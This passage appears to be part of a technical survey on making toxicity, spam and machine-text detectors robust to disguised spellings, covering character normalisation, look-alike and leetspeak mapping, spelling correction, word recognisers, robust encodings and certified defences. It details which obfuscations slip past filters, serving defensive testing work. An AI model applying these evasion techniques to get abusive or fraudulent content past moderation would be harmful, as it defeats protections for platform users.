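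None of this shows how well the replacements handle misspellings, and Llama Guard's high miss rate in the *TaeBench* tests is a reason to test them before switching. For a new project, a downloadable model is easiest to test properly because the tester controls when it changes.

A site that still uses Perspective can run it alongside the replacement until the end of December. It should send both services the same ordinary messages, toxic messages and misspelled versions. The site can then compare how many misspelled comments each service catches, at thresholds that give both the same false positive rate. People should label the messages, because a test that treats Perspective's scores as the correct answers will measure how closely the new classifier copies Perspective, mistakes included.

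### Rules for testing someone else's service

Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of each query because Perspective provided no version number. A test log should include the date of every score, the language setting, the attribute and the threshold.

Repeating a test on a later version or a different classifier requires the exact texts sent to the service, both clean and altered. Hartmann and colleagues could publish identifiers because their texts exist elsewhere, but a tester's own misspellings usually don't, so the tester needs to keep copies.

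Testers should score the clean and altered versions in the same session, even if a published dataset already has scores for the clean ones. Pozzobon and colleagues also advise benchmark owners to keep a control set, a fixed group of texts that they rescore whenever they add a model. A few hundred ordinary and toxic comments would be enough to test a filter. If their scores have changed since the last run, the service has changed, and the tester should rescore all the earlier texts before comparing results.

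Testers should repeat the test on a schedule as well as after announcements, since many updates are not announced. Each repeat should include the old misspellings, which show whether a known weakness has returned, and some new ones that the provider has never seen. Jigsaw trained its 2022 model partly on comments that users had sent to Perspective, unless they had set an option not to store them. Testers who left that option off may have added their test comments to the training data for a later model.

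## Correcting the text before it is classified

A site that uses another company's classifier can't retrain it, but it can clean each message before sending it. If cleaning turns "pr1ze" back into "prize", the classifier receives a word it can recognize. The table lists the usual steps in the order a system would run them, and each one also changes some harmless text.

| Step | What it repairs | Harmless text it can damage |
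|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | ｐｒｉｚｅ → prize | "10²" becomes "102" |
| Removing invisible characters | "prize" with a zero-width space inside | a family emoji splits into separate people |
| Mapping look-alikes | "prize" with a Cyrillic "р" | Russian "сахар" (sugar) becomes "caxap" |
| Mapping digits and symbols | pr1ze → prize | "1v1" becomes "ivi" |
| Rejoining spaced letters | p.r.i.z.e → prize | "what a s c a m" becomes "what ascam" |
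| Spelling correction | prixe → prize | the surname "Moran" becomes "moron" |

Several of these steps destroy information, so a site should keep the original message for moderators to read.

### Normalising characters and removing invisible ones

Unicode can store the same visible character in more than one way. "Å" may be one character (U+00C5) or a plain "A" followed by a separate ring (U+0041 and U+030A). Unicode normalisation converts such variants to a single form, chosen from four. NFC joins a letter and its accent where it can, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace stylised characters with plain ones. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, gives the example of a Gothic "𝔗", which becomes an ordinary "T" only under NFKC and NFKD.

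NFKC converts full-width letters and the decorative alphabets that people paste into posts to ordinary letters. It also erases meaningful distinctions, turning "10²" into "102". *Data interference* (2025), on text collections for linguistic research, notes that NFKC and NFKD are considered "destructive" for this reason. It adopts NFKC anyway and suggests recording the lost details separately.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms removes accents. To do that, a program splits each letter from its accent and deletes the accent, which turns "prïze" into "prize". In Spanish, the same step turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which can cause a false positive.

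Invisible characters are the easiest to deal with. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of machine-written text. They inserted zero-width characters into documents and then cleaned the documents. Cleaning restored 97% of them exactly, and every detector returned to its original performance.

Shill and Nandi altered human-written documents as well as machine-written ones, which most such tests don't do. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human documents, one detector flagged 98% of human documents with zero-width characters, and cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1%. Invisible characters can therefore cause false positives as well as help machine-written text avoid detection.

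The usual rule deletes every character Unicode classes as formatting, but this also damages Persian words and joined emoji. A narrower rule would delete these characters only between two Latin letters.

### Mapping look-alikes, digits and symbols

Unicode normalisation does not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, because they are different letters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters fooled another detector of machine-written text 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC normalisation. Using a table to replace common look-alikes with Latin letters cut the rate to 2%.

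A longer table can reverse more substitutions but also change more clean text. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs, mostly Cyrillic and Greek, with Unicode's list of confusable characters, which has 1,861 entries that map to plain characters. The full list reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, against 61.8% for the short table, but it also altered 15% of clean documents, against 3%. With the full list, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human-written text, while the short table caused no such increase. One problem is that the full list maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital "I" becomes a lower-case "l".

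A short table of character replacements fails when an evader uses a character that it lacks. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested this on fraudulent business emails. A model that combined many decision trees caught 93.12% of altered emails with a full table and 50.72% with an empty one. A logistic regression based on words caught about 99% either way, probably because the rest of the email contained enough other clues, which a short insult would not. The paper instead suggests that changing single characters has less effect on a model that uses whole words, but such a model loses an altered word completely.

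Mapping also goes wrong on text that is legitimately in another alphabet. All five letters of "сахар" have Latin look-alikes, so a simple table turns the word into nonsense. A program can avoid this by converting only words that mix alphabets, but an evader can write "cope" entirely in Cyrillic letters, so in an English message the program should check all-Cyrillic words too. Neither rule suits Uzbek, which people write in both alphabets. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) points out that Unicode's security guidance treats mixed alphabets as a warning sign, although they are ordinary in Uzbek.

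Digits and symbols need a second table. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for finding toxic messages in game chat, changes "1" to "i", "3" to "e", "4" to "a", "5" to "s", "7" to "t" and "$" to "s". The table corrects "pr1ze" but turns "c1aim" into "ciaim", because people also use "1" for "l". If applied to everything, it would also change "$57" to "sst" and "1v1", a common term in games, to "ivi". It is safer to accept a conversion only when the result is a known word and the original is not.

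Cleaning the training data in the same way can backfire. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of another detector of machine-written text, found that cleaning helped when the detector was in use, but cleaning the training text removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

### Rejoining letters and shortening repeats

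A program can rejoin "p r i z e" by looking for a run of single letters with spaces or punctuation between them. The one-letter words "a" and "I" can be mistaken for part of the run when they are next to it. Given "what a s c a m", the program has to try "what ascam" and "what a scam" and choose the one made of real words. Initials such as "J. R. R." need an exception.

Repeated letters present a similar choice. Shortening every run to two letters turns "goooood" into "good" but leaves "prizze" unchanged. Shortening each run to one letter repairs "prizze" but turns "good" into "god".

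Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured several of these repairs together. Their cleaner replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, rejoins spaced letters, shortens repeats and reverses leetspeak, but leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. They placed it before a Polish classifier with five harm categories and altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. The average F1 over the five categories was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

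| Alteration | F1 without cleaning | F1 with cleaning | Labels changed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% → 0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% → 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% → 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% → 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% → 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% → 7.8% |

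Cleaning the text recovered most of the loss from each single alteration except missing accents, which the cleaner was designed to ignore because the classifier already handled them well. It recovered only about half of the loss from combined alterations.

Górski and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular, since the cleaner reverses changes they made themselves. A person evading the filter would look for changes that it doesn't reverse. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the table doesn't show how often cleaning makes the classifier flag a harmless message.

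### How a spelling corrector chooses a word

Once the characters are clean, a spelling corrector looks for strings that are not in its dictionary. It lists the dictionary words within one or two edits and chooses the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \; P(x \mid w)\; P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Here $x$ is the typed string and $w$ is a candidate. $P(x \mid w)$ is the chance that somebody who meant $w$ would type $x$, and $P(w \mid \text{context})$ is the chance of seeing $w$ among the surrounding words. A simpler corrector uses the word's overall frequency instead of $P(w \mid \text{context})$.

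"Claim your prixe" shows the difference. The "x" key is next to "z", "c" and "d", so one likely typing slip would turn "prize", "price" or "pride" into "prixe". The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Relative chance of the slip | Uses per million words | Score by frequency | Uses per 1,000 times after "claim your" | Score by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| price | 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
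| prize | 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| pride | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The frequency score selects "price", which gives correct English but causes the spam filter to miss the message. The context score selects "prize". Pruthi and colleagues compared two free correctors and found that After the Deadline, which uses context, was much more reliable than Hunspell, which Linux applications use.

The formula assumes that the writer made a mistake, but an evader can test several spellings and keep one that the corrector gets wrong. For example, "prixe" would reliably get past a frequency-based corrector. The corrector also skips any string that is already a word, such as "fiend" for "friend". *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) adds that spelling checkers are ineffective when someone replaces the whole word, so they would not help with "clock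 app".

Correction harms ordinary writing mostly by changing names, slang and dialect. A surname that isn't in the dictionary may be turned into an insult, as "Moran" is. Sperduti and Moreo cite Plank (2016), who argued that text has no single standard form to correct it to, since "labor" and "labour" are both right. They also warn that standardizing text removes traces of dialect. Abusaqer et al. (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, kept their cleaning light because heavy cleaning can delete small cues to which group a hateful post targets.

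A more cautious corrector does less of this damage but leaves more disguises in place, as in the test by Ye and colleagues.

### Recognising words from their outer letters

Pruthi and colleagues replaced the ordinary corrector with a small neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended form of every word. They trained it separately from the classifier, so the same network can serve several classifiers and needs only ordinary unlabelled text for training.

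The design, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2017, is called a semi-character network. It describes each word in three parts:

- the first letter
- the last letter
- how many times each character occurs in between, in any order

Pruthi and colleagues' network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" has a first letter "b", a last letter "l", and one "a", "e", "f", "i" and "t" and two "u"s in between. "Beuatiful" is described the same way, so swapping letters inside a word doesn't change the input. But "trial" and "trail" also look identical, and the network has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. The encoding allows for 66 different characters, so each word becomes a list of 3 × 66 = 198 numbers. The network, an LSTM, reads these lists in both directions.

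The correction network trained on film reviews with damaged words and learned to output the originals. The damage took four forms, all inside the word: a dropped letter ("beatiful"), an added letter ("beauttiful"), two swapped letters ("beuatiful") and a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard ("beaytiful").

The network can output only words in its vocabulary, which Pruthi and colleagues limited to 10,000. For anything else, it outputs the unknown-word token. They tried three ways of handling this, which they call backoff strategies:

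- Pass-through sends the typed string to the classifier unchanged.
- Neutral backoff replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Background backoff asks a second network, which they had trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They first measured how well each version recovered words from text with one random error in every word of four or more letters, except very common words. Background backoff got 6.9% of words wrong and pass-through 10.2%. About 5% of the test words never appeared in the smaller training collection, so only the background network could recover them. The background network alone got 8.7% wrong, more than background backoff, because it had to choose among many more words.

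### The attack and the defence

In the main test, a program searched for one or two permitted edits to each film review that would make a BERT sentiment classifier mislabel it. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with each defence.

| Defence | Words recovered wrongly | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on randomly altered reviews | – | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
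| Adversarial training | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background backoff | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral backoff | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

One edit chosen by the program cut BERT's accuracy to 45.8%. Neutral backoff raised it to 75.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two points. When the program could only swap letters, accuracy with neutral backoff stayed at 88.3%. After the Deadline, the ordinary spelling corrector, recovered more words than pass-through or neutral backoff when letters were swapped or replaced by neighbouring keys, but fewer when letters were missing or added.

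Adversarial training hardly helped. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly added reviews that had fooled the classifier to its training set and retrained it, until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. The retrained classifier had a low training error but failed when the program altered words that had not been altered in its training data. The recogniser learns spelling directly from every damaged word, whereas the classifier is trained only on whether a whole review is positive.

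The edits rarely changed the meaning. Human readers found that 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, as did 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

This defence will probably work less well in a real filter, for two reasons. Pruthi and colleagues tested the network on the same four kinds of error that it had trained on, so the results don't show how it handles "pr1ze" or "p.r.i.z.e". Neutral backoff is also a strange choice for a filter. Losing one word from a film review does little harm because the remaining words usually still show the writer's opinion, but the disguised word in a spam message may be the only evidence. If the recogniser doesn't know "pr1ze" and replaces it with "a", the toy spam filter from the first section receives "claim your a" and scores it 0.23, the same as "claim your prixe" with no defence. Pass-through or background backoff keeps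 some of the evidence.

Neutral backoff also changed correctly spelled names. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, this lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%.

### Why better recognition was not always safer

Background backoff recovered words more accurately than neutral backoff, yet it gave less protection against the attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive. Let $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ be the altered versions of a sentence $s$, let $W$ be the word recogniser, and let $V$ turn its output into the units the classifier reads. Then

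$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

where $\#_u$ counts the distinct results and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over sentences. A sensitivity near 0 means that almost every alteration leads to the same input, and 1 means that each leads to a different one.

Suppose an attacker alters "dull" in ten ways, and the recogniser restores six of them to "dull" and does not know the other four.

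| Backoff | What the classifier receives | Restored correctly | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | "dull" and four different misspellings | 6 of 10 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Background | "dull", "dill" and "dual" | 8 of 10 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Neutral | "dull" and "a" | 6 of 10 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

Background backoff makes fewer mistakes than neutral backoff, but its mistakes vary. An attacker can make it produce "dill" or "dual", whereas neutral backoff can only produce "a". Each additional output gives the attacker another chance to fool the classifier.

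The measured values follow the same order. For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, average sensitivity over the four kinds of error was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with background backoff and 11.3% with neutral backoff. For a classifier that reads whole words, sensitivity with pass-through was also 11.3%, because the classifier replaces every unknown string with the same token.

This also explains why undefended classifiers that read smaller units were more fragile. One edit cut the accuracy of a whole-word network from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a character-only network from 70.3% to 32.6%. Every misspelling of "beautiful" is a new input to the character network, whereas the whole-word network usually receives the same unknown-word token and occasionally another real word.

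Low sensitivity is not enough on its own, since a recogniser that turned every word into "a" would have almost no sensitivity but would be useless. Pruthi and colleagues found that the most robust versions combined low sensitivity with few errors. Sensitivity usually mattered more, but only because all their recognisers already had reasonably low error rates.

### Attacks that ignore the training rules

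Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained Pruthi and colleagues' strongest recogniser and put it in front of another BERT sentiment classifier. The recogniser lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 88.5%. They then attacked the two together with Charmer, which can make up to ten edits. The original tests followed five rules about where an edit could go, and the table shows the results when they dropped one rule at a time for Charmer.

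| Rules that Charmer obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% |
| All except "never edit the same word twice" | 74.1% |
| All except "leave words under four letters alone" | 74.6% |
| All except "leave last letters alone" | 93.9% |
| All except "leave first letters alone" | 98.6% |
| All except "use only lower-case English letters" | 99.2% |
| None | 100% |

Even under all five rules, Charmer reduced accuracy to about 26%, far below the 68% that Pruthi and colleagues measured after two edits. Most of that difference probably comes from the larger number of edits Charmer could make. The recogniser still helped under these rules, since Charmer succeeded against the undefended classifier 96.7% of the time.

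The three most important rules follow from how the recogniser works. It relies most on a word's first and last letters, which were never altered in its training, so an edit there removes its main evidence. Its training also included no symbols or digits inside words. Cleaning the characters first would handle some of the symbols, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test the two defences together.

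With no restrictions on its edits, Charmer needed 1.28 edits on average to beat the defended classifier and 1.47 to beat the undefended one. The recogniser therefore made this attack slightly easier, perhaps because one edit to an outer letter can make it output an entirely different word. An operator who adds a corrector should attack the whole system again, since the corrector can also fail.

### Asking a language model to restore the text

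A language model can use far more context than a small recogniser. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) hides random words, has a model such as BERT fill the gaps, and repeats this several times before classifying the results. If an altered word is hidden, the model replaces it with one that fits. But it may also replace unaltered words, so "claim your prize" could become "claim your refund".

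Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the altered text instead. They altered the text with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, so the test did not involve misspellings. For news stories under the stronger version of the attack, they report that a BERT classifier's accuracy was 19.4% with no defense, 34.9% with the 2022 method and 81.3% with GPT-3.5.

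The 81.3% does not apply to a real filter, because the instructions to GPT-3.5 included the correct label, which a filter would not know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would label that way. When Moraffah and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%. That is still well above the undefended figure, but they appear to have altered the texts before adding the defence, so no attacker was searching for changes that would survive paraphrasing.

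Rewriting can also remove the evidence a classifier needs. Shill and Nandi paraphrased documents before giving them to a detector of machine-written text, and its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered documents. Similarly, a language model that corrects text for a toxicity filter might soften an insult, and the classifier would then pass the message. Testers should check for this on toxic messages in particular. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides matched plain and disguised versions of both neutral and toxic sentences, but its restoration task uses only the neutral ones. For toxic sentences, models either classify the disguised version or rewrite it without the toxicity, so neither task tests whether a model can restore the plain spelling and keep the insult, as a filter requires.

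GPT-3.5 is out of date, and the COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues suggests that newer models read ordinary misspellings well. There appears to be no published test in which a current model restores misspelled abuse for a separate classifier while an attacker searches for spellings that get through. A current model could also label the message directly, so restoring the text first mainly makes sense when a site has to keep its existing classifier or wants to send only the few messages with unrecognised words to the more expensive model.

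## Encodings that absorb typos, and provable guarantees

A spelling corrector has to guess which word the writer meant, and an attacker can search for spellings that make it guess wrong. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead assigns a shared code to words that a typo could confuse, along with their likely misspellings, and trains the classifier on the codes. If every allowed misspelling of a message produces the same codes, the classifier receives the same input each time, so its output can't change.

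The RobEn method assumes an attacker can make one typo in every word of a message. A typo can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but the first and last letters stay in place. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. The average film review has about $10^{97}$, compared with 5 million when an attacker can alter only two words.

### Stability and fidelity

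A good set of codes needs both stability and fidelity, which trade off against each other. Stability is high when the typos of a word map to few different codes, ideally one. Fidelity is high when different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can tell them apart. Giving every word the same code would maximize stability but eliminate fidelity.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, with invented frequencies: "price" (50% of uses), "piece" (25%), "claim" (15%) and "prize" (10%). "Prixe" could be a typo of "price" or "prize". "Peice" could be "piece" with two letters swapped or "price" with one letter replaced. "Prize" and "piece" share no typos, and "claim" shares none with the other words. RobEn gives an ambiguous typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, so "peice" gets the code of "price", although most people who type it mean "piece".

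If each word has its own code, fidelity is perfect, but with typos, "price", "prize" and "piece" can each end up with two different codes. The connected-component method removes this instability completely by linking any two words that share a typo and giving the same code to all words connected by a chain of links. "Prize" links to "price" and "price" links to "piece", so all three get the same code, even though "prize" and "piece" share no typo.

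The agglomerative method looks for a compromise. It starts with a separate code for each word, merges the two groups whose combination most improves a score, and repeats until no merge helps. The score is $\gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$, where $\gamma$ sets the balance between

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_i\rVert^2$$

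Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$, and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of codes that its typos can lead to. Each word has a vector $v_i$ with a single 1 in its own position, and $\mu_i$ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its group. Merging two common words therefore costs a lot of fidelity, while merging a rare word with a common one costs little. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the example gives:

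| Groups | Stability | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | −1.85 | 0 | −0.93 |
| "price" with "prize" | −1.25 | −0.17 | −0.71 |
| "price" with "prize" and "piece" | −1.00 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

The method merges "price" with "prize" and then stops. This hurts a spam filter because RobEn represents each group by its most frequent word, so "claim your prize" reaches the classifier as "claim your price". The toy spam filter from the first section would score it 0.23 and let it through, even though every word was spelled correctly. The two objectives account for spelling and frequency but not for which words matter to the classifier, so an operator should check which words have been merged with the ones the filter depends on.

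Jones and colleagues built their codes from the 100,000 most frequent words of a large English collection and set $\gamma$ to 0.3, the value that gave the best results on film reviews. Every string that is not a listed word or an allowed typo of one gets the same code for unknown words.

### Checking every allowed typo

With RobEn, a tester can calculate robust accuracy exactly, whereas an attack can only estimate it. The tester lists the codes that each word's typos can lead to, runs the classifier on every combination, and counts the text as correct only if every answer is right. For example, "Claim your piece" takes two runs if "piece" can become two codes and the other words only one each. Those two runs cover all the allowed typos because misspellings with the same codes give the classifier the same input.

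With agglomerative codes, 66% of film reviews had only one possible encoding, so a single run was enough. Only 0.009% of texts had more than 10,000 encodings, and Jones and colleagues counted those as failures.

They tested RobEn with BERT on six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding. The table shows average accuracy. The attack kept the five most promising partly altered texts at each step and tried only a few typos per word.

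| System | Clean text | Under the attack | Under every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| RobEn, connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, agglomerative | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The typo corrector is Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser with neutral backoff. Its true worst-case accuracy is at most 35.3%, so RobEn leads by at least 36 points on these typos.

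RobEn's main drawback is that accuracy on clean text fell by 10 points on average and by 15 on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Based on these averages, RobEn gives more correct answers than undefended BERT only if attackers have altered at least one message in seven. RobEn also encodes each word without regard to context, so the classifier cannot use the rest of a sentence to tell apart words that share a code.

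The guarantee covers only the allowed typos. The Charmer attack rarely beat RobEn under similar rules, but nearly always did once it could use characters other than lower-case letters. "Pr1ze" is not an allowed typo of "prize", so RobEn gives it the code for unknown words. Cleaning digits and symbols first would repair that spelling, but the guarantee would then also depend on the cleaning step.

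RobEn can also assign codes by other rules. For an attacker who could only scramble the inner letters of words, but could do so to every word, Jones and colleagues gave one code to all words with the same first letter, the same last letter and the same inner letters in any order. Scrambling then could not change a word's code, and accuracy was 81.4% on both clean and scrambled text.

### MockingBERT's case against RobEn

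Jezabek and Singh (2022) argue in *MockingBERT* that RobEn loses too much accuracy on clean text and discards information when a typo is ambiguous. They replace the tokeniser and the table that turns word pieces into lists of numbers with a small network that reads characters. The network trains on sentences with added typos and learns to produce the numbers that the original tokeniser and table would have produced for the correct spelling. The classifier needs no retraining.

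They compared the two on random samples of 500 texts from each of several review datasets. The attack could alter up to ten words, with four attempts at each. These are the results for BERT on two of the datasets, using agglomerative codes for RobEn and the version of MockingBERT that is not tuned to a particular task:

| System | IMDB reviews: clean | Typos inside words | Typos and spaces | Film sentences: clean | Typos inside words | Typos and spaces |
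|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| RobEn | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| MockingBERT | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

As Jezabek and Singh claim, MockingBERT loses less than RobEn on clean text. Across all the datasets, MockingBERT's better version lost at most 4.6 points, while RobEn's better version lost between 4.8 and 17.4. MockingBERT also did better in every comparison where the attack could split or join words. RobEn encodes words one at a time and was not designed to handle spaces, and on these two datasets it did worse than no defence.

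For typos inside words, MockingBERT and RobEn were roughly level on most datasets, and RobEn was 15 points ahead on film sentences, so the claim that MockingBERT outperforms RobEn is too strong. On clean film sentences, RobEn scored 83.1% in Jones and colleagues' tests but 75.8% in Jezabek and Singh's, so some of its clean-text loss may come from the way Jezabek and Singh set it up. MockingBERT's figures are estimates from an attack of at most 40 queries, and a stronger search would probably lower them.

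### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a classifier's output on a particular text. RobEn provides one whenever all the encodings of a text receive the same label. Other methods produce certificates without merging words, by calculating how far the classifier's scores can move.

Verified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It usually underestimates robust accuracy, because a proof can fail even when the text is safe. Accuracy under attack usually overestimates it, so the true value lies between the two.

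### Interval bounds for replaced letters

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that the correct label keeps the highest score after any set of up to $\delta$ permitted letter substitutions. They find the lowest and highest values each unit in the network's first layer could take under any of these substitutions, then use those ranges to calculate ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the final scores.

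Suppose the score for "spam" must lie between 1.2 and 3.0 and the score for "not spam" between −0.5 and 0.8. Then no permitted typo can change the label. If "not spam" could reach 1.5, the ranges would overlap and the proof would fail. The filter might still be safe, since the lowest "spam" score and the highest "not spam" score may never occur for the same typo.

Huang and colleagues trained small networks to keep these ranges narrow and compared them with networks trained in other ways. They could also find the exact worst case for film reviews with up to three substitutions by trying every permitted typo.

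| Training | Clean text | Under HotFlip | Under every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| For interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The third row is the best argument in this field for proofs. Adversarial training seemed to have almost solved the problem when tested with HotFlip, the gradient-based search, but the full check found a typo that caused an error in most of the reviews that had withstood HotFlip. The network trained for interval bounds lost 5.6 points of accuracy on clean text and had no such hidden failures. On news stories, it lost 1.9 points on clean text and got 87.1% right in the worst case with two substitutions.

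However, the proof covers only typos that change a letter to one particular neighbour on the keyboard, not insertions, deletions or swaps. A sentence with 26 letters therefore has only 2,951 versions with one to three typos. The networks had only a few layers, and the ranges widen with each extra layer, so the method does not carry over to models like BERT.

### Randomised deletion

Randomised deletion works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's predictions. It makes many copies of a text, deletes each unit of each copy with probability $p$, classifies the copies and takes a vote.

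Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del* (a different Huang), proved how many edits such a vote can withstand. Suppose a share $\mu$ of the copies votes for the winning label and an attacker replaces $r$ units. With probability $p^r$, the deletion step removes all $r$ of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The winning share can therefore fall to no less than $\mu - 1 + p^r$. With two labels, the vote stands as long as this is above one half, which gives a guaranteed limit of

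$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The full proof shows that the same limit holds for insertions and deletions. If $p$ is 0.9 and 99% of copies agree, the limit is six edits. It is still six if every copy agrees, so covering more edits requires deleting more of the text.

RS-Del's experiments were on malware detection, where the units are bytes of a program file. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the guarantee covered 137 byte edits for the median file. Moving the decision threshold raised that to as many as 582 edits for malicious files and weakened the guarantee for harmless ones, with no loss of accuracy. The same adjustment would suit a spam or toxicity filter, since evaders gain nothing from making a harmless message look harmful.

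*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text with RoBERTa and extended the proof to more than two labels. It counted edits in whole words separated by spaces, so changing "prize" to "p.r.i.z.e" is one edit, but changing it to "p r i z e" is five.

| Texts | Average words | Words deleted | Clean accuracy, RoBERTa alone | With deletion | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
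| News stories | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam and ordinary emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

The spam result is impressive, since the filter lost almost no accuracy and half of the emails keep their label whichever six words somebody changes. Long emails contain many clues, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to classify them. The guarantee is statistical because the system estimates the vote from a sample, and Huang and colleagues set the confidence level at 95%. Each certificate also took 5,000 runs of the classifier, which would be a heavy computing load for a busy site. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method by letting the deletion rate vary between texts.

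### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* calculates one for a classifier, using Levenshtein distance to measure changes to the text. If each edit can change the margin between the correct label and the next-highest-scoring label by at most $G$, a text with margin $m$ keeps its correct label after any $\lfloor m/G \rfloor$ edits. With $G = 1$ and a margin of 2.7, any two insertions, deletions or substitutions leave the prediction unchanged, including changes to a word's first and last letters and the use of symbols in the classifier's alphabet.

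The method calculates a constant for each layer from its weights and multiplies the constants together. During training, the researchers reduced each constant to 1 by dividing the layer's output. The proof then takes a single run of the classifier and, unlike randomised deletion, no sampling. On news stories this took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds to try every single edit.

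Accuracy drops sharply. On film reviews, the same small network got 87.2% right without the constraint and 66.6% with it. The best news classifier got 74.8% of clean stories right, but the proof succeeded for only 38.8% of stories at one edit and 13.9% at two. Trying every possible single edit showed that 62.1% of stories were actually safe, so the proof missed more than a third of them. Verified accuracy at two edits was at most 1.8% on the single-sentence film reviews of SST-2 and 6.8% on the longer IMDB reviews. It reached 75.3% on long fake-news articles, but that test used only 50.

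The experiments used networks with one convolutional layer, which looks at short runs of neighbouring characters. The proof does not extend to transformers, such as BERT and current language models, because their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit and changing one letter can change several of the units a tokeniser produces.

### Changes that no certificate covers

A limit of one to three character edits excludes most emoji and code words, such as "clock app" for "TikTok".

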